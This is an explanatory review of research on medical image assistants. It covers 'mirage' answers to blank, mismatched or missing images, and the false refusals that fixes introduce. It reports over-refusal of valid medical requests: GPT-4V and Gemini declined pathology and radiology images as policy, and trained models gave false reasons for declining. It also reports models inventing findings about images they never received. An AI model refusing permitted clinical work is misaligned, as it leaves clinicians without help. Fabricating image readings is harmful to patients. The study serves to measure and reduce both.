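Choosing the two wrong images at random worked as well as choosing one from the same domain as the question and one from another. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that they have not shown carefully chosen, similar-looking images to be necessary. That is fair, but about one in seven of the random images still came from the question's domain. The model saw perhaps 200 to 250 in-domain wrong images in training, which may have been enough. Random selection lowered accuracy on valid images from 51.8% to 48.4%.

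The ablations used only Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so other models may respond differently. The team repeated two of the tests with two more seeds, and the mirage rate stayed between 77.3% and 80.7% with generic refusals and between 4.2% and 12.5% with all four kinds of image. Doubling the number of training steps made the result worse, raising the in-domain rate from 17.8% to 29.0%, according to the judge that read only the replies. The work is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to repeat it.

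Using the same refusal sentence for blank and wrong images, rather than a different one for each, made no clear difference to the mirage rate. Developers can therefore choose the wording that is most useful to users, and separate refusals make it clearer what went wrong.

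## Prompts, demonstrations and separate input checks

TIDE changes a model's weights, so a hospital that can access a model only through an API cannot use TIDE. The hospital can still change the prompt or put a separate check between the user and the model.

### Instructions to abstain

The simplest option is to tell the model to decline when the image does not support an answer. Ahmed and colleagues tried this on the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using their 500 development questions. The mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 44.7% to 7.0%, but the model also declined 38.0% of the questions with valid images, up from 1.6%.

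They also tried a two-step prompt, in which the model first answered whether the image supported the question and only then answered the question. This nearly eliminated mirages (0.8%), but the model declined 71.4% of the valid questions. Accuracy on valid images was 23.6%, compared with 39.4% with the plain instruction and 49.0% with the original prompt.

The format of such a prompt seems to matter a lot. Miah and colleagues asked models for a label (related, unrelated or blank) and an answer in the same reply. Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled 85.1% of inputs correctly. Invalid inputs that it labelled as related made up another 7.2%, so valid requests that it rejected made up at most 7.7%. A quarter of all inputs were valid requests, so it rejected at most 31% of them. Both teams used the same ten datasets, so the difference from 71.4% probably comes mostly from the prompts.

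Weaker models could not do the task. BLIP2-OPT-2.7B labelled every input as related, and Phi-3.5-Vision labelled nearly every input as unrelated.

Other instructions in the prompt can also counteract an instruction to abstain. Asadi and colleagues found that a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence made mirages more frequent in the models they tested. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to answer directly doubled the original model's mirage rate but raised a TIDE-trained model's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%. A careless prompt may therefore weaken trained refusals less than refusals that depend on the prompt.

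### Worked refusals in the prompt

A prompt can also contain demonstrations, which are sample questions with the desired replies. The model imitates them without any change to its weights. *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations* (Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani, 2025) used this method to make medical assistants refuse harmful requests, such as a request for ways to use a CT scan for insurance fraud.

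The researchers had WizardLM-13B, a language model without safety training, write harmful questions about various types of scan, and they paired each question with a refusal. GPT-4o wrote harmless questions with ordinary answers. The researchers placed a few randomly chosen pairs before each request. They tested two versions of LLaVA-Med on 660 medical images, each with harmful and harmless questions.

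| Model | Refusals in the prompt | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med v1 | 0 | 72.6% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-Med v1 | 2 | 17.9% | 30.6% |
| LLaVA-Med v1 | 16 | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 0 | 61.5% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 2 | 44.8% | 4.4% |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 16 | 47.3% | 4.7% |

Two examples drastically changed the first model's behaviour, and it refused harmful requests more selectively than chance. A filter that blocked requests at random would have had to block about three quarters of the harmless ones to let through so few harmful ones. The second model's behaviour changed much less, so the effect depends on the model. The team identified refusals by keywords such as "sorry", so all these rates are approximate.

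Adding harmless questions with answers to the demonstrations reduced the unnecessary refusals, but the effect depended on the order. When the refusals came last, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. When they came first, it refused few harmless requests but answered harmful ones almost as often as it did without demonstrations. Xue and colleagues chose a random order as a compromise.

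These results are weak evidence about invalid images because the demonstrations were text only. A model can recognise a request for help with fraud from its wording, but a question about a blank image is usually worded like any other. Training on generic refusals had the same weakness in the TIDE experiments. Useful demonstrations would have to pair the same question with valid and invalid images, as TIDE does. Each extra image adds hundreds of tokens to the prompt, and the model must be able to handle several images without confusing them.

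Text-only demonstrations are more promising for handling missing inputs, because a request whose upload failed also contains only text. A prompt could include the question "What grade is this tumour?" with a reply asking for the slide, and a general question with an answer, much as PathChat's training data did. Xue and colleagues did not test this.

### TC-LIA, a gate based on image–question similarity

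An input gate is a separate check that decides whether a model may respond to a given image and question. To detect missing inputs, the software can easily count the files it received, but it must also determine whether the request refers to a file.

Detecting blank and wrong images requires examining the picture. Miah and colleagues developed a gate called TC-LIA (Text-Conditioned Layer-wise Internal Alignment), which starts with three pixel statistics. The first measures how much grey values vary across the whole image, which is zero for a black square. Random noise varies a great deal, so the second measures whether some patches vary more than others, as they do in most real pictures. The third, spectral flatness, is high when coarse and fine detail are equally strong, which is typical of noise.

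The gate then measures how well the picture matches the question. It uses CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on images and captions so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. The CLIP encoders stay frozen, meaning that their weights do not change. One of them turns the question into a vector $t$. The other processes the picture in patches through many layers, and at each layer $\ell$ the gate averages the similarity between $t$ and the ten patches that match it best:

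$$s_\ell = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in \text{top 10}} \cos\big(P(h_{\ell j}),\, t\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell j}$ is the vector of patch $j$ at layer $\ell$, and $P$ is the step that CLIP normally applies after its last layer to make image vectors comparable with text vectors. CLIP was not trained to use $P$ on earlier layers, so the scores from those layers are rough. Miah and colleagues rely on how the scores change through the layers. If the picture shows what the question is about, they expect some patches to match the question more closely in later layers. If it does not, the scores should stay fairly flat.

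Four numbers summarise the result: the ordinary CLIP similarity $f$ between the whole picture and the question, the average $L$ of $s_\ell$ over the later half of the layers, the gain $G$ from the earlier half to the later half, and the slope $S$ of a straight line through all the layers. The final score is

$$\text{IAS} = 0.50f + 0.25L + 0.15G + 0.10S$$

Suppose the encoder has four layers, and a slide with a matching question scores 0.10, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.24. The early average is 0.11 and the late average is 0.21, so the gain is 0.10, and the slope is 0.048 per layer. With $f = 0.30$, the total score is about 0.22. A picture of something else might score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, with $f = 0.15$, for a total of about 0.11. A threshold between the two totals would let the first request through and trigger a fixed refusal for the second.

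In this example, the gain and slope contribute less than a tenth of the first score, and they also seem to matter little in practice. A classifier that Miah and colleagues trained on $f$ alone labelled 82.1% of inputs correctly, compared with 83.5% for the full score. Changing the encoder made more difference. When combined with the blank check, SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, scored a valid request above an invalid one 90.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for TC-LIA's score. A developer could therefore start with plain SigLIP similarity and lose little.

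The optional ensemble combines the similarity measures with the pixel statistics, an estimate of whether the picture is medical, and the vision-language model's own label for the input. Miah and colleagues trained it on 4,000 labelled examples. The ensemble needs the model's reply, so it withholds bad answers after the model has run, whereas TC-LIA alone can block a request beforehand. The checks add about 0.17 seconds to a reply that takes 2.7 seconds. An ensemble trained with InternVL2-8B averaged 85.3% accuracy with 13 other models, compared with 86.0% for ensembles trained separately for each model.

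### What the published rates count

Miah and colleagues tested 14 models on 19,004 samples, in which each question came with its own image, a wrong image from the same domain, a wrong image from another domain, and a black image. They define the mirage rate as the number of invalid inputs a model answers divided by the number of all requests, valid and invalid. Three quarters of the requests are invalid, so a model that never declines has a mirage rate of 75%. Multiplying the mirage rate by 4/3 gives the share of invalid inputs the model answered.

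| Model | Original model | Original model, share of invalid inputs | Prompt asking for a label | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 76.4% | 11.5% | 6.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 68.9% | 91.9% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 71.3% | 95.1% | 27.5% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 96.8% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.6% | 98.1% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.7% | 98.3% | 7.2% | 6.0% |
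| Gemma3-4B | 73.9% | 98.5% | 60.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 74.7% | 99.6% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 74.9% | 99.9% | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | 75.0% | 100% | 18.9% | 6.0% |

TC-LIA alone has a rate of 7.5% with every model because its decision depends only on the image and the question. It lets through one invalid input in ten. The ensemble's rates range from 5.9% to 7.2% across the 14 models, and it lets through roughly one invalid input in twelve.

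The first and last columns use different measures, so they are not directly comparable. For the original models, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply expressed uncertainty, so a truthful description of the wrong picture counted as a mirage. This helps explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 98.3% of invalid inputs here but had a mirage rate of 45.0% in Ahmed and colleagues' test. For the gates, the rate includes every invalid input that gets through, even if the model would have declined it. The original models are probably better than the table suggests, and a model behind a gate may produce fewer mirages than the gate's rate implies.

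A gate also blocks valid requests. TC-LIA makes errors on 16.5% of all requests, including 7.5 percentage points from invalid inputs that it let through. If the other 9 points were all valid requests that it blocked, it would have blocked 36% of the valid requests. Some of these errors may be harmless confusions between blank and unrelated images, but Miah and colleagues report that the gate detects blank images almost perfectly, so most are probably blocked valid requests.

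Blocking valid requests matters more outside the benchmark, where invalid inputs presumably make up much less than 75% of requests. If 10 of 1,000 requests are invalid, a gate with these error rates would stop nine of them and could block as many as 356 of the 990 valid ones. Few clinics would accept that, so a developer would have to choose a more lenient threshold and let more invalid inputs through.

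TC-LIA is weakest on wrong images from the same domain. On ReXVQA's chest X-rays, it scored the right image above another X-ray 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. CLIP learned from captioned pictures of all kinds, so its similarity score may reflect little more than that both images are chest X-rays. When a request has several images, the gate checks only the first, so it would miss a wrong second slide.

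The gate does not enforce an assistant's scope either, because an out-of-scope image can match its question. The estimate of whether an image is medical could serve as a crude scope check, though Miah and colleagues use it only to support the relevance decision. Such a check would stop a photograph of a dog but would let an X-ray through to a pathology assistant.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

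Another kind of check runs the model a second time without the image and compares the answers. Asadi and colleagues point to a companion study, *MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a heart-disease assistant from Stanford that does this. The assistant has separate vision-language models for electrocardiograms (ECGs), heart ultrasound and cardiac MRI. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, sends each question to the relevant models and combines their answers.

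The check has three steps, according to AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), the project's code repository:

1. The orchestrator rephrases the question three times and compares the answers.
2. It sends the same question without the image and flags the answer as a possible mirage if the model is similarly confident.
3. It computes a confidence score from the agreement between the rephrasings and the difference that the image made. If the score is low, the user gets a refusal or a warning.

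AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0% for the whole MARCUS system, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. The check seems to account for the difference, because Asadi and colleagues write that the separate models still produce mirages about as often as the leading general models. These are the developers' own figures. A system that refused everything would also score 0%, but MARCUS answered 70% of questions about combined tests correctly. If the check was running during that test, the system declined at most 30% of the questions.

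The second step should work well for a failed upload, because the model receives the same input in both runs, so the answers should agree and trigger the flag. A blank image would probably trigger it too. But another patient's ECG can change the answer as much as the correct ECG would, and the check would then pass it.

The check can also flag valid answers, because a model that correctly reads a normal ECG may give the same reply without one.

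Checking whether a model answers rephrased questions consistently probably adds little. In a test by Miah and colleagues on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this check separated valid from invalid inputs only slightly better than chance (55% versus 50%). A model can give perfectly consistent answers based on the text alone.

*ECG Mirage* (2026) shows that comparing a model's performance with and without an image can be misleading. Models received a patient's records with the patient's own ECG, another patient's ECG or no ECG, and had to predict intensive-care admission and clinical deterioration. MedGemma did better with the correct ECG than with none, but no better than with another patient's, so the improvement apparently did not depend on the ECG being the patient's own. A check like that of MARCUS could make such a model seem to be using the image.

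The procedure also takes more computation than TC-LIA, because it needs at least four model calls per question, while TC-LIA needs one pass through a much smaller encoder.

### Gates compared with training

Ahmed and colleagues compared TIDE with eight existing detection methods, each used as a gate in front of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. TC-LIA was not among them, although three of its four authors also worked on TIDE. The most similar method tested was the SigLIP gate, which declines when the similarity between image and question is too low. Another strong method was a probe that reads the model's internal activations before it starts to reply. The probe can't be used with most commercial models because it needs access to those activations.

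The team set each threshold on separate questions, aiming to roughly match the share of valid requests that one of the TIDE-trained models refused. The table gives the results on the 500 development questions.

| Method | Mirage rate on invalid inputs | Valid requests declined | Accuracy on valid requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| SigLIP gate | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
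| Probe | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| TIDE | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |

The SigLIP gate matched TIDE's mirage rate and declined slightly fewer valid requests, but its accuracy was seven points lower. Of the valid requests they answered, the model behind the gate got 52% right and the TIDE-trained model got 64% right. A gate can only discard answers, and low similarity between image and question does not mean the model would have answered wrongly. The TIDE-trained model may have declined more of the questions it would have got wrong. It had also been trained on 3,000 questions from the same datasets, which probably improved its answers regardless of which requests it declined. Putting the gate in front of a model trained only on valid images would show how much of the advantage comes from training on those questions.

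Qwen2.5-VL-7B also suits gates unusually well because it had the lowest original mirage rate in the main comparison. The original model handles any invalid input that gets past a gate, and most other models are more likely to respond with a mirage. For example, TIDE lowered InternVL3.5-8B's mirage rate from 76.0% to 16.5%, while the model declined 2.6% of valid requests. The SigLIP gate, with its threshold set to decline the same share of valid requests, lowered the rate only to 32.5%.

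Ahmed and colleagues repeated this comparison on the 1,000 test questions for all 15 training runs. In two runs, the original model already declined more valid requests than the trained one, so no threshold could make the two rates equal. Of the other 13 runs, TIDE had a clearly lower mirage rate in nine and the gate in one. Ahmed and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same test questions, which favours the gate.

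A stricter threshold, which the team had fixed in advance, reversed the result on mirages. The gate cut every model's mirage rate to between 5.6% and 8.3%, clearly below TIDE's in 11 of the 15 runs. But it left 25% to 35% of valid requests unanswered, and TIDE was more accurate in 14 runs. A developer who cannot retrain a model can therefore use the gate to reduce mirages to a similar level, but fewer users with valid requests will get a correct answer.

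Combining the two methods helped little. Adding the SigLIP gate in front of the TIDE-trained model from the table lowered the mirage rate from 6.0% to 3.9%, but it also raised the share of valid requests declined from 29.2% to 43.8% and reduced accuracy to 35.0%. With either method, most of the remaining mirages occurred on wrong images from the same domain, so the gate caught few of the cases that training had missed and added its own mistakes on valid images.

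## Refusing valid medical requests

Gates, cautious prompts and refusal training all reduce mirages partly by making the assistant decline more requests, including some valid ones. These false abstentions can leave a clinician without help on a usable image.

### Why one error rate is not enough

The mirage rate and the false abstention rate mean little separately, because a model can bring the first to zero by refusing everything and the second to zero by never refusing. After training on valid images alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined none of the 500 valid development questions but produced mirages for nearly all the invalid ones.

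The sum of the two kinds of error depends on how many requests are invalid, so adding them together does not solve the problem. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, three quarters of the inputs are invalid, so refusing everything is wrong only 25% of the time. If 2% of a clinic's requests were invalid, refusing everything would be wrong 98% of the time, and never refusing would be wrong only 2% of the time. By that count, a model that never refuses would score better than all 15 TIDE-trained models, even if a mirage does far more harm than a needless refusal.

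Accuracy can also mislead, because most benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer even when refusing is correct. With the exam figures withheld, GPT-5 declined 11.2% of the questions in *JMed48k* and GPT-5 mini declined 20.3%. Restoring the figures appears to raise GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 23.1 percentage points if these refusals count as errors, but the gain is 12.2 points if they are excluded.

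### What TIDE costs on valid images

On average, TIDE raised the false abstention rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 2.6% to 14.8%. The four runs gave very different results.

| Model | Mirage rate on invalid inputs | Valid requests declined | Accuracy on valid requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
| Seed 0 | 14.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| Seed 1 | 5.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| Seed 2 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
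| Seed 3 | 12.1% | 7.1% | 51.7% |

The two runs with the fewest mirages declined the most valid requests. InternVL3-8B showed the same pattern more strongly, with one run declining 6.2% of valid requests and the other 44.3%. The seven models trained only once declined between 2.6% and 9.5%, but a second run of any of them might have declined far more.

Refusal training may harm larger models less. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL declined 4.6% of valid requests after training, and its accuracy hardly changed, but this result also comes from a single run.

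Refusal rates vary widely across fields. In the preliminary study, the model trained with stage 2 alone declined 49% of the valid questions in PathVQA and 33% in ReXVQA, compared with 5% in DocVQA and none in TextVQA. Each rate comes from only 39 questions. Datasets with more false abstentions also tended to have more mirages on in-domain wrong images (a rank correlation of 0.82 across the ten datasets). Both errors probably occur because the model cannot reliably tell the right slide or X-ray from a similar one.

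Some of the PathVQA refusals may be reasonable. Lu and colleagues checked that dataset by hand while looking for a way to test PathChat, and found so many kinds of low-quality example that they wrote their own questions instead.

A false abstention also does less harm if the model would have answered wrongly. On the development questions, the version trained only on valid images declined nothing and got 56.2% right. The version trained on all four kinds of image declined 22.2% and got 51.8% right. Declining at random would have lowered accuracy by about 12.5 points, but it fell by only 4.4. If the two versions are otherwise equally skilled, about four in five of the refusals replaced a wrong answer. The stated reason for refusing was still false, and a clinician who reads that the image does not show what she asked about may look for a filing error that never happened.

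### Blurred images

The stage 2 model refused more valid images as Ahmed and colleagues increased the blur. To show whether those refusals prevented errors, the table divides the replies into refusals, right answers and wrong answers. A judge that read only the replies identified the refusals. It counted hedged replies as refusals, so the original model's starting refusal rate is higher here than in other tests.

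| Blur strength | Original: declined | Right | Wrong | Trained: declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 45% | 45% | 22% | 51% | 27% |
| 2 | 9% | 43% | 49% | 27% | 47% | 27% |
| 4 | 13% | 36% | 51% | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| 8 | 27% | 23% | 49% | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The original model mostly kept answering as the images got blurrier, and about half of its replies were wrong at every blur level. At blur strength 4, the trained model gave as many right answers as the original and far fewer wrong ones. At strength 8, its share of right answers was 9 points lower than the original's, but its share of wrong answers was 39 points lower, which is a good tradeoff in medicine.

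With lightly blurred images, however, the trained model declined about 5% more of the questions than it did with sharp images. Its share of right answers fell by 4 points while its share of wrong answers stayed the same, so the extra refusals brought no benefit.

An assistant should refuse a blurred image only when the blur has removed the detail the question depends on. A blurred chest X-ray may be useless for finding a hairline rib fracture but still clear enough to show a large collection of fluid.

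### Adjusting the balance after training

Adjusting the number of training steps or the learning rate gives developers little control over the balance between mirages and false abstention. Doubling the training steps cut false abstention from 22.2% to 7.8% but raised the mirage rate. A lower learning rate had the opposite effect, raising false abstention to 38.6% and cutting the mirage rate to 3.8%. But in the same kind of training, changing the random seed alone moved false abstention between 5.0% and 25.0%.

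Ahmed and colleagues found a more direct method. Both of TIDE's refusal sentences begin with the same token, so the model's decision to refuse depends largely on the first token of its reply. They added a number $b$, called a bias, to that token's score before the model chose. The model always picks the most probable token, so it now starts a refusal only if

$$\frac{p_{\text{refuse}}}{p_{\text{other}}} > e^{-b}$$

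Here $p_{\text{refuse}}$ is the original probability of the refusal token and $p_{\text{other}}$ is that of its strongest competitor. Without a bias, the model refuses when $p_{\text{refuse}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{other}}$. With $b = -1.792$, it refuses only when $p_{\text{refuse}}$ is more than about six times $p_{\text{other}}$. For example, if the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.15, the ratio is 5.3, so the model now answers. If they are 0.90 and 0.05, the ratio is 18 and the model still refuses.

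The table shows the effect on the seed 2 model, using the development questions.

| Bias | Valid requests declined | Mirage rate | Accuracy on valid requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 6.0% | 45.4% |
| −0.708 | At most 20% | 7.7% | 50.0% |
| −1.792 | 10.0% | 10.3% | 54.0% |
| −2.750 | At most 5% | 12.1% | 55.4% |

Cutting false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% raised the mirage rate by only 4.3 points. The team chose the biases on the same questions it used for testing, but the result barely changed when it chose them on one half of the questions and tested on the other (false abstention was 11.4% and the mirage rate was 10.5%).

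The bias also explains much of the difference between seeds. Without it, the mirage rates of seeds 0 and 2 were 8.1 points apart. When the team set both models to decline the same share of valid requests, the gap fell to at most 2.7 points. The two models had learned to separate valid from invalid images about equally well and differed mainly in how readily they refused.

The bias cannot make the model better at telling similar images apart. When the seed 2 model declined 10% of valid requests, it still produced mirages for 27.0% of in-domain wrong images.

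This method requires access to the token scores but not to the training data. The method should also suit PathChat, whose two refusal sentences both begin with "Sorry", although nobody has reported trying it.

### Errors per 1,000 requests

Whether TIDE's average cost is acceptable depends on how many requests are invalid, and no study has measured that in a clinic. Let $n$ be the number of invalid requests in every 1,000, divided equally between blank, in-domain wrong and out-of-domain wrong images. With the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B,

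$$\text{mirages prevented} = n \times (0.450 - 0.094)$$

$$\text{false refusals added} = (1{,}000 - n) \times (0.148 - 0.026)$$

| | 20 invalid requests | 200 invalid requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages before training | 9 | 90 |
| Mirages after training | 2 | 19 |
| Mirages prevented | 7 | 71 |
| False refusals before training | 25 | 21 |
| False refusals after training | 145 | 118 |
| False refusals added | 120 | 98 |

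With 20 invalid requests, training adds about 17 false refusals for each mirage it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if a mirage does more than about 17 times as much harm as a false refusal. With 200 invalid requests, it adds about 1.4 false refusals per mirage prevented. Training adds as many false refusals as it prevents mirages when roughly a quarter of all requests are invalid.

The seed 0 model is a much better option than the average. With 20 invalid requests, it would prevent 6 mirages and add only 9 false refusals, while the seed 2 model would prevent 8 mirages and add 220 false refusals. Few hospitals would accept 211 more false refusals to avoid two more mirages, so a developer who expects few invalid requests should choose a model like seed 0 or apply a bias to the seed 2 model.

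The number of mirages that training prevents also depends on the kind of invalid input. It would prevent about 15 if all 20 images were blank, but only about three if they were all wrong images from the same domain. A simple pixel check can catch black images without refusing many valid ones, so a system that already has one gains less from the training.

Despite the 120 added refusals, average accuracy on valid requests rose slightly, from 47.0% to 49.1%, or about 20 more right answers among the 980 requests. But the team trained the model on questions from the same datasets, so accuracy might not improve in the same way on a hospital's own questions.

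### What each error costs a clinician

A mirage is most harmful when nobody compares it with the image. An invented normal result may end the investigation, whereas an invented tumour will often lead to a second look, which takes time and worries the patient.

A specialist who gets a false refusal can still read the image herself. A false refusal does more harm in a clinic with no pathologist, one of the settings where Lu and colleagues expect an assistant to be most valuable. A mirage is also more dangerous there, because the staff are less able to recognise it.

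Frequent false refusals also make the correct ones less useful. In the example with 20 invalid requests, the trained model would refuse about 145 valid requests and 18 invalid ones. Only about one refusal in nine would be correct, and clinicians would probably start to ignore the refusals. With 200 invalid requests, three refusals in five would be correct.

A request for another image can inconvenience a user much less than a flat refusal. A user whose upload failed or who attached the wrong file can fix the problem in seconds if the reply includes instructions. TIDE's refusal sentences include a reason but no request. A reply such as "This looks like a liver slide, but you asked about a lung biopsy. Is this the right file?" would also let a user with a valid image correct the model.

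Asking for the image again does not help when the image is valid, because the user will send the same file and probably get the same refusal. It also fails in a system that processes scans overnight with nobody there to respond, so such a system should queue the case for a person to check. If the stored file is poor, getting a better one may require another X-ray or even another biopsy, so the assistant should say what it can still read before it suggests repeating the examination.

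### Refusals as company policy

The refusals described so far happen because a model misjudges an image, but general-purpose assistants have also refused valid medical images as a matter of policy. When Lu and colleagues compared PathChat with OpenAI's GPT-4V in February 2024, GPT-4V often replied that it could not interpret pathology images and advised consulting a professional. The researchers sent each refused question up to two more times.

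| Questions | Asked | Answered within three attempts | Still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, image only | 52 | 28 | 24 (46%) |
| Multiple choice, image and clinical context | 52 | 47 | 5 (10%) |
| Open-ended | 260 | 222 | 38 (15%) |

The first two rows use the same 52 images, so image quality can't explain the difference. Adding a short clinical summary made GPT-4V answer most of the questions it had refused. The summary may have made the request look more like a teaching case, but Lu and colleagues did not test why it helped.

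Refusals account for only part of GPT-4V's poor score. It answered 25% of the image-only questions correctly when refusals counted as errors, and about 46% of the 28 it did not refuse. PathChat answered about 79% of those 28 correctly.

More recent evidence on over-refusal is thin. Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study*, gave 16 valid urological images, including X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI, to four consumer chat applications in May 2025. Gemini refused all 16 and Copilot refused four, three of them ultrasound images. ChatGPT-4o and Grok refused none. Every refusal was a content-policy message, so the test does not show whether Gemini could have read the images.

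With so few images, Copilot's true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Yudovich and colleagues asked each question only once, and the companies have since replaced these models. The differences between the applications are still too large to be due to chance, so a hospital has to test the product it will use. Asadi and colleagues later found that Gemini-3-Pro would diagnose images it had never received, so a strict policy in one version of a product is weak evidence that the next version will be strict.

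AI companies seem to have become less cautious overall. According to AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, medical disclaimers appeared in 19.6% of chatbot replies about mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs in 2023, but in 1.05% in 2025. This is only indirect evidence that refusals also became rarer, since a disclaimer is not a refusal.

Many open-weight and medical models instead answer when they should refuse. They attempt nearly every case in a radiology test and are often wrong with medium to high confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A developer who adapts one of these models is therefore more likely to start with too few refusals than too many.
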